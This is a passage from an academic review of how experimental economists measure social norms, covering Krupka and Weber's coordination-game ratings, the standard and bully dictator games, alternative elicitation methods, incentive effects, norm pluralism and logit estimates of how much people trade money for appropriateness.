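Suppose a dictator values a dollar at one unit of utility and her *γ* is 2.9. In the standard game, keeping everything is worth 10 − 2.32 = 7.68 and splitting equally is worth 5 + 2.52 = 7.52, so she keeps everything. In the bully game, taking everything is worth 10 − 2.61 = 7.39 and leaving the money as it is is worth 5 + 2.70 = 7.70, so she leaves it. Her choice differs even though her values and the amounts of money at stake are the same in both games.

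### What the dictators did

A separate group of students at Carnegie Mellon University then played the games for real money. Krupka and Weber recruited them at the end of large lectures and gave each dictator an envelope of $1 bills. Dictators went into the hallway one at a time, divided the money between two envelopes, dropped the recipient's envelope into a sealed box and left, so nobody could connect a decision with a person. In the bully game, both envelopes held five bills at the start.

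| Amount left for the recipient | Standard game | Bully game |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 16 |
| $1 to $4 | 24 | 15 |
| $5 | 8 | 18 |
| More than $5 | 4 | 5 |
| All dictators | 52 | 54 |

Among dictators who left the recipient at most $5, 17% chose an equal split in the standard game and 37% in the bully game. Krupka and Weber's regression, which controls for class size, gives a p-value below 0.001. Comparing the two percentages directly gives about 0.03, which still supports the first prediction.

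The evidence for the second prediction is much weaker. Among dictators who left less than $5, 40% left nothing in the standard game and 52% in the bully game. The regression gives a p-value of 0.03, but a plain comparison gives about 0.3. The number of dictators who left nothing was 16 in both games. The percentage rose because fewer people in the bully game left between $1 and $4, and additional equal splits seem to account for most of that difference.

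A model based only on final payoffs can't produce these results. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, for example, a dictator who ends up with $8 while the other player has $2 gets a utility of 8 − 6*β*, where *β* measures her guilt at being ahead, whether she gave $2 or took $3. Even if people differ in *β* and choose partly at random, the model predicts the same distribution of choices in both games if the two groups of dictators are alike.

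Payoff models have a related difficulty with another pair of games, which John List ran in 2007. Dictators divided $5, and in one version they could also take $1 from the recipient. With that option, far fewer shared the money equally, and those who gave anything tended to give less. Some of the change came from the many people who took the dollar, but under these models an extra option shouldn't make someone who preferred giving $2.50 to giving $1 reverse that preference. Krupka and Weber's raters judged keeping the whole $5 much less harshly when the dictator could have taken money, with the mean rating rising from -0.75 to -0.26. Ratings also helped explain choices in a game that dictators could quietly leave, and they found that similar weights on money and appropriateness fitted several of the experiments.

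These results show that dictators respond to something about the action itself, and that other people's ratings predict the response fairly well. They don't show that dictators are following social norms. A dictator like Anna, who acts on her own convictions, may think that taking $3 is worse than failing to give it. She would then behave differently in the two games even if she had no idea what anyone else thought. A dictator like Ben would do the same because of what he expects others to think. Krupka and Weber measured the ratings of one group and the choices of another, so they couldn't compare any dictator's choice with that dictator's own view.

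### Personal views drop out by design

The raters' own opinions matter only as clues to what others will answer. Suppose Anna joins an office where everyone else thinks employees should reply to messages on Sundays. She finds this unreasonable, but if a researcher pays her to match her colleagues' ratings, she should rate replying "very appropriate", and so should Ben, who has no opinion.

One advantage of this method is that Anna doesn't have to confess an unpopular view, since she would lose the bonus by reporting an opinion she knows is unusual. The disadvantage is that the ratings can't distinguish people who agree with a norm from people who merely know about it. In Office B, most employees see no duty to reply on Sundays but believe that their colleagues do. Raters there would probably agree that replying is appropriate, and the researcher would see a strong norm. To discover that most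 employees privately reject it, the researcher would also have to ask for their own views.

The ratings are closer to normative expectations than to empirical expectations about what people will do. Krupka and Weber point out that 83% of raters called an equal split very appropriate in the standard game, although only a minority of dictators chose one. They also cite a study by Krupka, Leider and Jiang, who separately asked people what they expected others to do and found that these expectations were not the main influence on the ratings.

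### Guesses about guesses

A rater has to guess what others will *answer*, rather than simply what they think, and they are trying to guess what everyone else will answer. Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2021), in *Law and Norms*, explain the difficulty in terms of orders of belief. Anna's own view of what is appropriate is a first-order belief. Her belief about what her colleagues consider appropriate is second-order, and this is the normative expectation that the researcher wants to measure. But if her colleagues are reporting their own second-order beliefs, she has to form a third-order belief about those. If she thinks they have reasoned this far too, she has to go one step further, and so on.

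These levels of belief can differ. Suppose each employee in an office has seen a survey in which most colleagues say that nobody need reply on Sundays, and each thinks they are the only one who has seen it. Everyone's normative expectation is relaxed, but everyone believes that their colleagues still expect disapproval. A rater who wants the bonus should therefore call silence on Sundays "inappropriate", although she believes that most of her colleagues consider it fine. Two-step elicitation would record her normative expectation correctly, because it pays her to guess other people's own opinions.

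Lane and colleagues reply that the instructions use so much normative language that second-order beliefs become the most salient thing to coordinate on. People who solve the game by looking for a focal point may never start reasoning through successive orders of belief.

Their experiments support this reply, at least for familiar situations. They asked British participants about behaviour just inside and just outside a legal limit, such as selling alcohol to someone aged 18 years and 1 month or 17 years and 11 months. Some samples played the coordination game. Another took part in a version of two-step elicitation, in which one group gave its own opinions and a second group guessed the most common opinion in the first. The second group therefore had no reason to think about guesses about guesses. In the general population, the mean rating of the alcohol sale fell by 0.86 at the legal limit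 in the coordination game and by 1.10 in the second group's guesses. Both methods generally showed large falls for selling alcohol, the age of consent and undeclared cash at customs, and smaller falls for speeding and drink-driving.

The samples came from different years and recruitment companies, so the exact figures aren't strictly comparable. People also know these laws well, and probably know that others know them. The secret survey is different, and similar cases could arise whenever private opinion has changed faster than people's perception of it. A researcher who suspects this should use two-step elicitation, or at least compare the two methods.

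### Other things that raters could agree on

Raters could also coordinate on something unrelated to appropriateness. After their first test with the four faces, Fallucchi and Nosenzo made the broadest smile slightly larger than the others, and 88% of players in a simple coordination game then chose it. The researchers placed the faces beside the four appropriateness ratings, with the broadest smile next to "very socially appropriate", and asked 773 online workers to rate the standard dictator game. One group saw no faces, one saw four equal faces and one saw the enlarged smile. If raters were coordinating on whatever stood out, the faces should have drawn them towards "very appropriate".

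| Gift out of $10 | "Very appropriate", no faces | Equal faces | Enlarged smile |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 4% | 3% | 5% |
| $5 | 86% | 81% | 80% |
| $8 | 38% | 54% | 53% |
| $10 | 37% | 53% | 52% |

The faces made no significant difference to ratings of gifts of $5 or less, including giving nothing, although the experiment was large enough to detect fairly small effects. For gifts of $8 or more, where opinions were already divided, about 15 percentage points more raters chose "very appropriate". This suggests that people fall back on other cues when the norm is unclear. But Charness and colleagues report that Fallucchi and Nosenzo could not reproduce this effect in a second study, so it may have been a chance finding.

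Raters might more realistically coordinate on the law. In the experiments by Lane and colleagues, they could have matched each other's ratings by calling everything legal "appropriate" and everything illegal "inappropriate", whatever the norm. The researchers tried to prevent this by explaining in the instructions that appropriateness and legality can differ. If raters had used the law anyway, their ratings should have dropped sharply at every legal limit. In the student sample, however, the mean rating fell by only 0.27 between driving at 69 and 71 mph on a motorway with a 70 mph limit, and the regression showed no significant break at the limit.

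Lane and colleagues also tested invented limits. In the speeding story, the driver recalls a petition arguing that speeds up to 75 miles per hour are appropriate and higher speeds inappropriate, which gave raters a clear rule to coordinate on. Yet among the 653 people who played the coordination game, none of the five invented limits produced a drop in ratings that was significant at the 5% level. The closest to significance was a fall of 0.22 in the customs story, compared with 0.88 at the real limit. This is better evidence than the faces provide because the invented limits were relevant to the situation.

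Krupka and Weber's worry about offering a neutral option also seems to have been exaggerated. Without one, raters must call even a trivial choice, such as the colour of a notebook, appropriate or inappropriate. Bogliacino, Aycinena and Kimbrough, in *Eliciting normative expectations with coordination games allowing for neutral report*, added the answer "neither socially appropriate nor inappropriate", recognising that people might choose it simply because it stood out. According to Charness and colleagues, the results gave no sign of this, and raters may have used the option to report real neutrality. Highlighting one of the standard answers did not distort the ratings either. A neutral option therefore seems worth including when a researcher isn't sure that any norm exists.

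These tests compare groups of raters, so they don't show whether an individual was undecided between two answers. In *Identifying the Ranking of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, Schmidt (2019) lets each person spread points over several ratings instead of betting on one. Someone who splits 100 points 55 to 45 between "somewhat appropriate" and "somewhat inappropriate" is clearly undecided, but the original game would record only the first rating.

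### Who rates, and whom they try to match

A dictator who has just kept all the money has a reason to think that keeping it is acceptable. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014) tested whether this affects the ratings. Of their 114 students in Maastricht, 38 rated the dictator's options after only reading about the game, and 76 rated them after playing it in pairs. Dictators earned €10 for matching another dictator's rating, and recipients for matching another recipient's. Dictators who expected each other to rate selfish choices leniently would therefore have had a financial reason to do the same.

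The three groups gave similar ratings. Keeping everything received a mean rating of -0.81 from the uninvolved students, -0.86 from dictators and -0.84 from recipients. The equal split received 0.82, 0.84 and 0.84. The groups did not differ significantly on any action, though groups of 38 are too small to rule out modest differences. Erkut and colleagues contrast this with a study by Rustichini and Villeval, who asked for *personal* judgements of fairness before and after several games. People who had acted against their original judgement tended to revise it afterwards to fit what they had done. Paying people to match others may prevent this, since reporting a convenient opinion pays only if others report it too.

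Experience may still matter. Charness and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had previously taken part in dictator games rated such games differently from newcomers, although the two groups' ratings of everyday situations did not differ.

Ratings depend more on whom the raters are trying to match than on the raters' own role. Krupka and Weber describe a further study, *When in Rome*, on tipping and punctuality. Foreign-born students in the United States gave different ratings when they had to match American students than when they had to match people from their home country, and the differences fitted what is known about the two countries' norms. The students evidently knew both sets of norms and reported whichever would earn the bonus. The 2008 version of Krupka and Weber's paper allows for this by giving each group *g* its own ratings, written *R_g* here, which affect a person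 only when she sees herself as a member of *g*.

Charness and colleagues report two studies in which people with different social identities, such as Republicans and Democrats, drew on their own group's norms only after the experimenter made the identity salient. If a researcher asks a mixed sample to match "other participants", the raters will probably look for a standard that everyone in the sample would recognise, and the norms of smaller groups may disappear from the results. When two different actions both receive high ratings, the averages also can't show whether one norm permits both or two groups hold different norms.

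The researcher therefore has to choose the reference group before collecting ratings, and it should be the group that matters to the people whose choices the ratings are meant to explain. In a study of a financial firm, Stephen Burks and Krupka separately measured what advisers and their supervisors considered appropriate towards clients. Advisers may know both standards, but which one affects their behaviour depends on whose opinion they care about when dealing with a client, and the ratings don't measure that.

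## Choosing a measure and checking that it worked

To find out what a group considers appropriate, a researcher can ask people for their own ratings, pay them to guess other people's ratings, or pay them to match each other's ratings. There is no official record of the norm to check the answers against, so researchers have to judge a measure indirectly, for example by testing whether participants understood the task, whether other methods give similar results, and whether the ratings predict what people do.

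### Five methods, two games

*Measuring social norm variation across contexts* (Huffman, Kohno and colleagues, 2025) compared five methods using Krupka and Weber's standard and bully games, in which a dictator reaches the same final divisions of $10 by giving or by taking. The study recruited 751 American adults online, and each person rated the actions in one game using one method. One group gave their own ratings of how socially appropriate each action was, without a bonus. Two groups guessed the first group's most common rating, and two played the coordination game. In each pair, only one group could earn a $2 bonus.

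The table shows the mean ratings of the five divisions that leave the dictator with more than $5. These means are calculated from the regression that Huffman and colleagues published.

| Task | Standard game | Bully game | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own rating, unpaid | -0.25 | -0.68 | 0.43 |
| Guess the most common own rating, paid | -0.28 | -0.64 | 0.36 |
| Guess the most common own rating, unpaid | -0.41 | -0.68 | 0.27 |
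| Coordination game, paid | -0.42 | -0.64 | 0.22 |
| Coordination game, unpaid | -0.40 | -0.57 | 0.17 |

All five groups judged taking more harshly than giving too little, so Krupka and Weber's main finding doesn't depend on their method. The gap between the two judgments was smallest in the paid coordination game, at 0.22, which is close to the original gap of about 0.19 for the same divisions. It was largest when people gave their own ratings, at 0.43, and only this gap differs significantly from the paid coordination game's at the 5% level.

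A larger gap isn't necessarily more accurate, since nobody knows the gap's true size. Huffman and colleagues suspect that the coordination game understates it, because players who are unsure how others will answer may base their ratings on the final amounts of money, which are the same in both games. The researchers also suggest that uncertainty may push answers towards some intermediate default. If that default is the middle of the scale, this explanation fits the figures poorly, because coordination players' ratings in the standard game were further from zero than those of people who gave their own ratings.

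### Did people understand the task?

Before rating anything, participants answered a multiple-choice question about how they were supposed to respond. Almost half of the coordination players got it wrong at the first attempt, compared with fewer than 10% of those who gave their own ratings. The question was easier for people giving their own ratings, because they had only two answers to choose from, one obviously wrong, while the other groups had three. But the instructions for the paid coordination game also make the mistake more likely, because participants have to say whether they *believe* an action is appropriate but are paid for giving the most common answer.

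Even so, this confusion probably doesn't explain the small gap. Participants had to find the right answer before continuing. Anyone who still reported their own opinion would have answered like the group with the largest gap, widening the gap in the coordination game. The instructions for the unpaid coordination game asked plainly for a guess at the most common rating, and the gap there was no larger. König-Kersting (2024), in *On the robustness of social norm elicitation*, likewise found that a compulsory comprehension question helped people remember the task but didn't significantly change their ratings.

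Misunderstanding matters more when a researcher compares each person's own view with their beliefs about others. If Anna reports her own opinion in both tasks, she will appear to think that everyone agrees with her. Averages may hardly change, but the researcher would misclassify her.

### Which ratings predicted choices best

Huffman and colleagues then used each set of ratings to predict the choices of Krupka and Weber's 106 dictators, with one weight for money and one for appropriateness. They compared the models using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a measure of fit on which lower scores are better. The scores were 417.8 for people's own ratings, 419.6 for the paid coordination game, 421.3 for the unpaid guesses, 421.5 for the paid guesses, and 422.5 for the unpaid coordination game.

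These differences are small. All the models have two parameters, so half the difference in AIC is the difference in log-likelihood. The dictators' choices were exp(1.86/2), or about 2.5, times as probable under the own-rating model as under the paid coordination game model. Another sample of 106 dictators could easily reverse the order. A larger gap between the two games didn't always mean a better fit, since the paid guesses had the second-largest gap but fitted the choices less well than the paid coordination game.

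When participants in this experiment gave their own ratings, they rated what was *socially* appropriate, which the instructions defined as behaviour that most people agree is "correct" or "ethical". These ratings are therefore not personal norms. Huffman and colleagues treat them as beliefs about society's standards, but concede that personal opinions may have influenced the answers.

That influence could explain why these ratings predicted choices well. If many dictators, like Anna, act on convictions that the raters share, a measure that mixes the raters' own views with their beliefs about society will predict the dictators' choices better than a pure measure of the social norm. Predictive success is evidence that a measure captures something relevant to behaviour, but it can't show that the measure captures normative expectations. Huffman and colleagues recommend caution about using own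 ratings for controversial topics, where personal views and social standards are more likely to differ and people have more reason to misreport their views.

### Why another comparison favoured the coordination game

Bogliacino and colleagues compared three methods: the coordination game, two-step elicitation, and a new method in which people distribute tokens over actions. They used three versions of the dictator game, which differed in how the money was divided at the start, and found that the coordination game predicted behaviour best.

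The two comparisons contradict each other less than they seem to. Unpaid ratings of social appropriateness, which ranked first in the study by Huffman and colleagues, weren't among the three methods in the other comparison. In the Huffman study too, paid coordination fitted the choices slightly better than paid guesses about others' opinions, although Huffman and colleagues considered that result inconclusive.

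The answer format probably also matters. As Charness and colleagues explain, the second step of two-step elicitation measures what share of people can be expected to consider each action the most appropriate one, whereas the coordination game measures how appropriate people consider every action. Suppose that 90 out of 100 people name giving $5 of $10 as the most appropriate action, four name giving $4 and two name giving nothing. The share rises by only 0.02 between giving nothing and giving $4. In Krupka and Weber's standard game, the appropriateness rating rose by 0.94 between the same two actions. With shares like these, it would be hard to explain why 24 of the 52 dictators in that game gave between $1 and $4, because doing so would have earned them almost no more approval than keeping everything.

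Huffman and colleagues removed this difference by having every group use the same four-point scale. Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger also used a common scale in their experiments on legal limits, and the two methods gave consistent results. Charness and colleagues suggest that the common scale could explain the agreement. König-Kersting found no significant difference between the coordination game and a two-stage method in the standard dictator game. A researcher who wants to predict choices among many actions should therefore ask for a rating of each action, whichever method they use.

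The comparisons also differed in whose behaviour they predicted. Huffman and colleagues used 2024 ratings from adults of all ages to predict the choices of students who had played more than a decade earlier. Their ranking of methods might have been different if the raters and dictators had come from the same group.

### When personal opinions stand in for a norm

Large surveys often ask people for their own opinions, and researchers then treat the most common opinion as the country's social norm. Barigozzi and Montinari (2023), in *From Personal Values to Social Norms*, tested this shortcut on 1,501 Italians. Their survey contained five claims about gender roles, four of them from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. Participants first guessed how most people of their own sex, age group and part of Italy would respond to each claim. They could earn €3 for each answer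 that matched the most common one, though only a random tenth of them were paid. Later in the survey, participants said how much they themselves agreed with each claim, without a bonus.

People described their own views as more progressive than the norm. For three claims, including one that university matters more for a boy than for a girl, "strongly disagree" was the most common answer both for people's own views and for the norm, but more people chose it as their own view. The difference mattered more for the claim that a woman should be ready to cut her working hours for family reasons. In many groups, women most often strongly disagreed with this claim themselves but most often expected other women to agree. A researcher who asked only for the women's own opinions would miss the pressure they believe they face.

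Barigozzi and Montinari suggest that people may want to appear progressive, either to others or to themselves. The survey provides no way to tell this bias from real pluralistic ignorance. Everyone also answered the questions in the same order, so some people may have adjusted their own opinion to set themselves apart from the majority they had just described. Barigozzi and Montinari cite evidence that the order makes little difference, but randomizing it would have tested this directly.

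### Does it help to pay people?

Payment usually makes little difference to ratings in simple sharing games. Huffman and colleagues found no significant overall effect, and neither did König-Kersting, who tested several versions of the coordination game with 1,228 online workers. Veselý had earlier reported the same for the ultimatum game. Uninvolved raters have little reason to answer falsely in these games, so a bonus may have few false answers to correct.

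Fallucchi, Fromell and Nosenzo (2026), in *Incentivizing social norm elicitation*, studied other situations with 5,114 participants. In their first experiment, 1,105 people read about a doctor who ignores a beggar, a company that raises the price of a drug when demand increases, and a student who walks off with a lost wallet. Everyone tried to give the most common rating, and about half could earn £1 per match. Of those offered the bonus, 60% correctly described the task and 50% remembered a detail from the last story, compared with 57% and 46% of those not offered it. Neither difference is statistically significant.

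The bonus didn't have the harmful effects some critics feared. In the beggar story, the doctor had read an article claiming that ignoring beggars was "very socially appropriate", which gave raters an easy answer to coordinate on. But the mean rating was almost the same with the bonus (0.29) as without it (0.28). The chance to earn money also didn't make people more tolerant of profit-seeking. They rated the drug company's price rise slightly less appropriate when they could earn a bonus (-0.87 compared with -0.79).

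In the second experiment, people copied out ten strings of letters and numbers. The researchers then told each person that they had done better or worse than another participant, whom they had chosen so that this was true. They asked each person how appropriate it would be to give a 50p bonus to whoever had performed better. As before, participants had to try to give the most common rating.

| Reward for a matching rating | Told they did worse | Told they did better |
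|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| £1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

People's unpaid ratings favoured the rule that suited them, but this bias disappeared when they were paid. The effect is small on a scale from -1 to 1, and it varied between the two unpaid rounds of data collection, from 0.01 in one to 0.11 in the other. Fallucchi and colleagues collected the paid answers in a separate round instead of randomly assigning payment, so some other difference between the rounds could have contributed. The £1 reward was also twice what people stood to gain from the rule, and it might not be enough if the rule affected their salary.

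Payment also improved understanding in this experiment. Of the paid participants, 72% described the task correctly, compared with 61% of the unpaid participants. Huffman and colleagues also found that participants made fewer comprehension errors when offered a bonus.

Unpaid ratings don't always show bias. In a third experiment, Fallucchi and colleagues asked 1,497 men to match other men's ratings of behaviour such as career-related sexism. Some saw a photograph of a male researcher and others a female one. The men expected women to judge the behaviour more harshly, so those shown the woman might have altered their ratings to please her. They didn't, even when unpaid. A bonus is therefore most useful when raters would benefit from a particular answer.

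### How an average can hide two camps

Most measures of norms produce one average per action. An average makes sense if a group has a single norm, but a group may have several, or none. In the example of work messages, suppose that employees of three offices honestly give their own ratings of replying on Sunday and of waiting until Monday. The figures are invented.

| Office | Employees | Reply on Sunday | Wait until Monday |
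|---|---|---|---|
| C | 50 | 1 | -1 |
| C | 50 | -1 | 1 |
| D | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 50 | -1 | -1 |
| E | 50 | 1/3 | -1/3 |
| E | 50 | -1/3 | 1/3 |

In every office, both actions have a mean rating of zero. In Office C, two camps hold opposite norms. In Office D, half the employees consider either action fine, and the rest think one should send a short acknowledgement on Sunday and a full answer on Monday. In Office E, nobody cares, and employees pick one of the two middle ratings arbitrarily because the scale has no neutral option.

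The spread of the ratings distinguishes Office E from the others. The standard deviation for each action is 1/3 in Office E and 1 in Offices C and D. But even a full breakdown of the ratings for each action can't distinguish C from D, because in both offices each action gets 50 ratings of 1 and 50 of -1. To tell them apart, the researcher has to look at how each employee's rating of one action relates to their rating of the other.

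The coordination game makes this harder. If all 100 employees know that 60 of them approve of replying on Sunday, the 40 who disapprove should also rate it "appropriate", and the researcher would not learn about the minority. When ratings vary, the raters may belong to groups with different views or may be unsure which answer is most common. Krupka, Leider and Jiang therefore also asked people how sure they were of each rating.

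A small spread can also be an artefact of the scale. On a scale from −1 to 1, the standard deviation can't exceed √(1 − *m*²), where *m* is the mean rating, so it has to be small when the mean is close to either end. In the paid groups studied by Huffman and colleagues, the standard deviation was 0.38 for an equal split and 0.88 for giving everything away. The means were 0.83 and 0.04, so the largest possible standard deviations were 0.56 and 1.00. The spreads were 67% and 88% of these limits, which suggests a much smaller difference in disagreement than the raw standard deviations do. Charness and colleagues knew of no study that had corrected for this.

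Several norms may exist even in the dictator game. Kimbrough and colleagues repeatedly asked adolescents in different countries to rate it in the coordination game, then used latent class analysis, which sorts people into types by the pattern of their answers. Panizza, Dimant and colleagues (2023) report in *Measuring Norm Pluralism and Tolerance* that an earlier version of this study found five types, although the average ratings closely resembled those from other samples. The coordination game pays everyone to give the same answer, so the different types must reflect either mistakes or doubt about which view is most common.

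A neutral option helps when there may be no norm. Bogliacino and colleagues found that people still used it to report neutrality when they could also answer "I don't know", and that adding the neutral option slightly improved predictions of behaviour in the dictator game.

### Betting on a spread of answers

Several newer methods let people say how widely they think answers vary. In Bogliacino and colleagues' token method, participants first distribute 100 tokens over the actions according to how morally worthy they consider each one. They then predict how ten other participants distributed theirs on average. Their chance of winning a prize depends on how much their prediction overlaps with the true average. If someone predicts 70, 20 and 10 tokens for three actions, and the true averages are 60, 25 and 15, the overlap is 60 + 20 + 10 = 90, which gives a 90% chance of winning. Because the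 prize is fixed, a better chance of winning is equally attractive to cautious and adventurous participants.

According to Charness and colleagues, this method avoided the false consensus that can distort two-step elicitation. But the first step still relies on unpaid answers. The tokens also show only how actions compare, so someone who approves of all the actions equally will spread their tokens evenly, as will someone who disapproves of them all equally.

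Dimant's method asks for a similar prediction but pays for it differently. One group of participants plays a game and says what one should do in it. A second group distributes ten points over the possible answers according to how likely they think each is. A quadratic scoring rule, which rewards people for stating probabilities accurately, determines the payment:

*Q* = 0.5 + *p* − 0.5 × (sum of the squares of all the stated probabilities),

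where *Q* is the payment in dollars and *p* is the probability that the participant gave to the answer that turns out to be correct. Suppose that players can contribute between 0 and 4 tokens to a common pool. Maya thinks there is a 60% chance that the other person said 4 tokens, a 30% chance of 3 and a 10% chance of 2. If she reports these beliefs, the sum of the squares is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. She therefore earns 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.23 = $0.87 if the answer is 4, $0.57 if it is 3 and $0.37 if it is 2. Her expected payment is $0.73. Putting all her points on 4 tokens would earn her $1 if she were right and nothing otherwise, an expected payment of only $0.60.

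The rule encourages Maya to report her beliefs accurately only if she wants to maximise her average earnings. She could guarantee herself $0.60 by giving each of the five answers two points. If she dislikes risk, she may prefer this to gambling for a slightly higher average, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that she has no idea what others think.

When the method works, it shows whether a person sees the group as united, divided or merely varied. That perception may affect how much people reveal their own preferences. In *Strategic Behavior with Tight, Loose, and Polarized Norms*, Dimant, Gelfand and colleagues (2024) showed people different distributions of other participants' behaviour. Personal traits and values played a larger part in people's choices when others' behaviour varied widely or was polarised than when it was uniform. People's behaviour under a uniform norm is therefore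 likely to be a poorer guide to what they value.

In Schmidt's version of the coordination game, people spread 100 tokens over the four ratings of a single action and earn €0.20 for each token on the rating that attracted the most tokens overall. Unlike tokens spread over actions, tokens spread over ratings show whether people approve or disapprove of the action. Schmidt found that people who were less certain of the norm were less likely to follow it.

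But people who are uncertain don't always have a reason to spread their tokens. Suppose Maya thinks "somewhat appropriate" has a 55% chance of winning and "somewhat inappropriate" a 45% chance. If she divides her tokens 55 to 45, she can expect to earn 0.55 × €11 + 0.45 × €9 = €10.10. If she puts them all on "somewhat appropriate", she can expect to earn 0.55 × €20 = €11. A participant who divides her tokens is probably both uncertain and cautious, but one who bets everything on a single rating may be just as uncertain. People also have no financial reason to put tokens on a rating they know only a minority supports.

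### Drawing several norms

None of these methods can distinguish Office C from Office D, because they don't show which combinations of ratings people think others hold. The norm-drawing task by Panizza and colleagues does show this. Participants first draw up to ten norms that they think exist in the group, each marking every action as appropriate, inappropriate or neither. They then divide 100 imaginary people among these norms. Their chance of winning a prize equals the overlap between this division and the average of all participants' divisions. The overlap shrinks if they leave out a norm that others include, or assign people to one that nobody else draws.

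Panizza and colleagues tried the task with 820 Americans. Some considered a dictator game, and others a game in which one person divides money among three people. In some versions of both games, a charity replaced a recipient. On average, participants drew four to five norms, even for the dictator game. Participants assigned no norm more than 41 of the 100 imaginary people on average in any version. Yet the average ratings for the dictator game looked much like those from Krupka and Weber's method, so the averages alone would not have revealed this variety.

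These figures describe how many norms people *think* exist, which may be more than actually do. Offering space for ten drawings might suggest that several are expected. Charness and colleagues note that the task may also tire people when there are many possible norms. Three ratings and five actions give 3⁵, or 243, possible profiles. Panizza and colleagues kept to three ratings because their pilot studies suggested that more would make it harder for people to coordinate.

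The answers were nonetheless related to behaviour. Participants who drew only one norm punished dictators and choosers more often and more severely than those who drew several. This fits the idea that recognising other legitimate views makes people more tolerant, although people who see only one norm may be stricter for other reasons. *Measuring norm pluralism and perceived polarization in US politics* (Panizza, Dimant and colleagues, 2024) later applied the approach to political disputes and found different norms within the parties as well as between them. Asking only for "the Republican norm" or "the Democratic norm" would have hidden the disagreement within each party.

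### Matching the measure to the question

Researchers can check any measure they choose on a situation with an obvious norm, such as stealing a wallet, and on a trivial choice.

| What you want to know | Measure to use | Sign that it failed |
|---|---|---|
| What people themselves think is right | Unpaid question about their own view, without the word "socially" | Answers change when people have more privacy or stand to gain from a particular view |
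| What each person thinks others believe | Two-step elicitation, with a bonus for correct guesses | People with opposing views each guess that most others agree with them |
| How appropriate a group considers each of many actions | Coordination game with a neutral option | Many people misdescribe the task, or ratings favour the raters' own interests |
| Whether any norm exists | Coordination game with a neutral option, plus a trivial choice for comparison | The trivial choice appears to have a norm too |
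| How varied people think others' views are | Predicted distribution, with payment by overlap or a quadratic scoring rule | People spread their points evenly even where the norm is obvious |
| How unsure people are of an action's rating | Schmidt's tokens over ratings | People put all their tokens on one rating but say they are unsure of it |
| Whether people see several norms in a group | Norm-drawing task | People draw several norms for an act that almost everyone condemns, or their drawings look random |
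| Which measure best predicts behaviour | Several measures, each with a separate random group from the population whose choices are to be predicted | The ranking changes with a new sample of choices |

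## Estimating how much norms and personal views weigh in a choice

Two players in a dictator game may agree that keeping $8 out of $10 is somewhat inappropriate, yet one keeps the $8 and the other splits the money equally. Ratings can't explain the difference because they show what a group approves of, not how much each person cares about acting appropriately. Researchers estimate this by combining the ratings with real choices to see how much money people give up to act more appropriately.

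### Money and a social norm

In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, Krupka and Weber estimated a simple version of their model in which every dollar is worth the same:

*u* = *βπ* + *γN*.

Here *π* is the money the dictator ends up with, *N* is the action's mean appropriateness rating, *β* is the weight on each dollar and *γ* is the norm weight. (The letter *β* stood for other things in the models of guilt and of inverse reinforcement learning.)

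People don't always choose the action with the highest *u*, since they make mistakes and care about things that the model leaves out. The conditional logit, a standard statistical model of choice, allows for this by turning utilities into probabilities:

probability of an action = exp(*u* of that action) ÷ (sum of exp(*u*) over all available actions).

To estimate the weights, an analyst lists every action that each person could have taken, with its payoff and rating, and marks the one they chose. In Krupka and Weber's experiment, 106 dictators had eleven options each, which makes 1,166 rows of data. A computer then searches for the values of *β* and *γ* that make the actual choices most probable. Anything that affects all of a person's options equally, such as their mood, cancels out of the formula.

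The ratio of the weights is easier to interpret than the size of a single weight, which means little because it also depends on how predictable people are. If both weights double, people still trade off money and appropriateness at the same rate, but they choose the better option more consistently.

### What appropriateness was worth to dictators

Krupka and Weber estimated *β* = 0.656 and *γ* = 1.858. Moving from "very inappropriate" (-1) to "very appropriate" (1) raises the rating by 2, so an average dictator would give up about 2*γ*/*β*, or $5.66, to make the move.

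Suppose a dictator must either keep $8 or split the money equally. The table shows how the model calculates the chance that she keeps $8 in the standard game, where she gives money, and in the bully game, where she takes it.

| Keeping $8 instead of $5 | Standard game | Bully game |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from $3 more | 0.656 × 3 = 1.97 | 0.656 × 3 = 1.97 |
| Loss from a lower rating | 1.858 × 1.31 = 2.43 | 1.858 × 1.60 = 2.97 |
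| Difference in utility | -0.47 | -1.00 |
| Chance of keeping $8 | 39% | 27% |

The same weights can be applied to all eleven actions and compared with what the dictators did.

| Left for the recipient | Standard, predicted | Standard, actual | Bully, predicted | Bully, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23% | 31% | 24% | 30% |
| $1 to $4 | 48% | 46% | 40% | 28% |
| $5 | 19% | 15% | 27% | 33% |
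| More than $5 | 10% | 8% | 10% | 9% |

The model correctly predicts that equal splits will be more common and small gifts less common in the bully game, but the changes it predicts are too small. It also underestimates how many people leave nothing. One likely reason is that it gives every dictator the same weights, although some probably care only about money and others care a lot about the norm.

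Krupka and Weber also fitted the model to choices from two earlier experiments. Very appropriate behaviour was worth $5.68 in the one where dictators again had $10, but only $2.67 in the one where they had $5. Both values are a little over half the sum at stake, so people may judge the cost of good behaviour relative to that sum. Pooling all three experiments gives $4.95. Weights from the $10 games predicted too much fair behaviour in the $5 game, and Krupka and Weber expect that much higher stakes would also require different weights. The estimate of $5.66 therefore shouldn't be applied to decisions about a salary or a house.

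### Adding a person's own view

Krupka and Weber's *γ* may also reflect choices that dictators made out of personal conviction. Bašić and Verrina therefore added the personal norm as a separate term:

*u* = *βπ* + *γS* + *δP*.

*S* is how appropriate the person believes society considers the action, *P* is how appropriate they consider it themselves, and *δ* is the weight on *P*. Both ratings run from -1 to 1. Each person has their own *S* and *P*, whereas Krupka and Weber used the same average rating for everyone.

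The experiment took place at the University of Cologne in 2019 with 250 participants. They first rated online the possible actions in four games. For *S*, they rated each action "according to the opinion of the society", independently of their own opinion, and earned €0.30 whenever they gave the most common answer. For *P*, they gave their own opinion regardless of what others thought, without a bonus. The two tasks came in random order, and participants didn't know about the second while doing the first.

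Between 23 and 30 days later, they came to the laboratory and played the same games for money, which nobody had told them they would do:

- In the dictator game, they divided €10.
- In a dictator game with a tax, they had €12, but the recipient got only 60% of anything they sent.
- In the ultimatum game, responders named the smallest share of €10 that they would accept.
- In the third-party punishment game, an observer with €5 could spend €1 or €2 to take €3 or €6 from a dictator who had shared too little.

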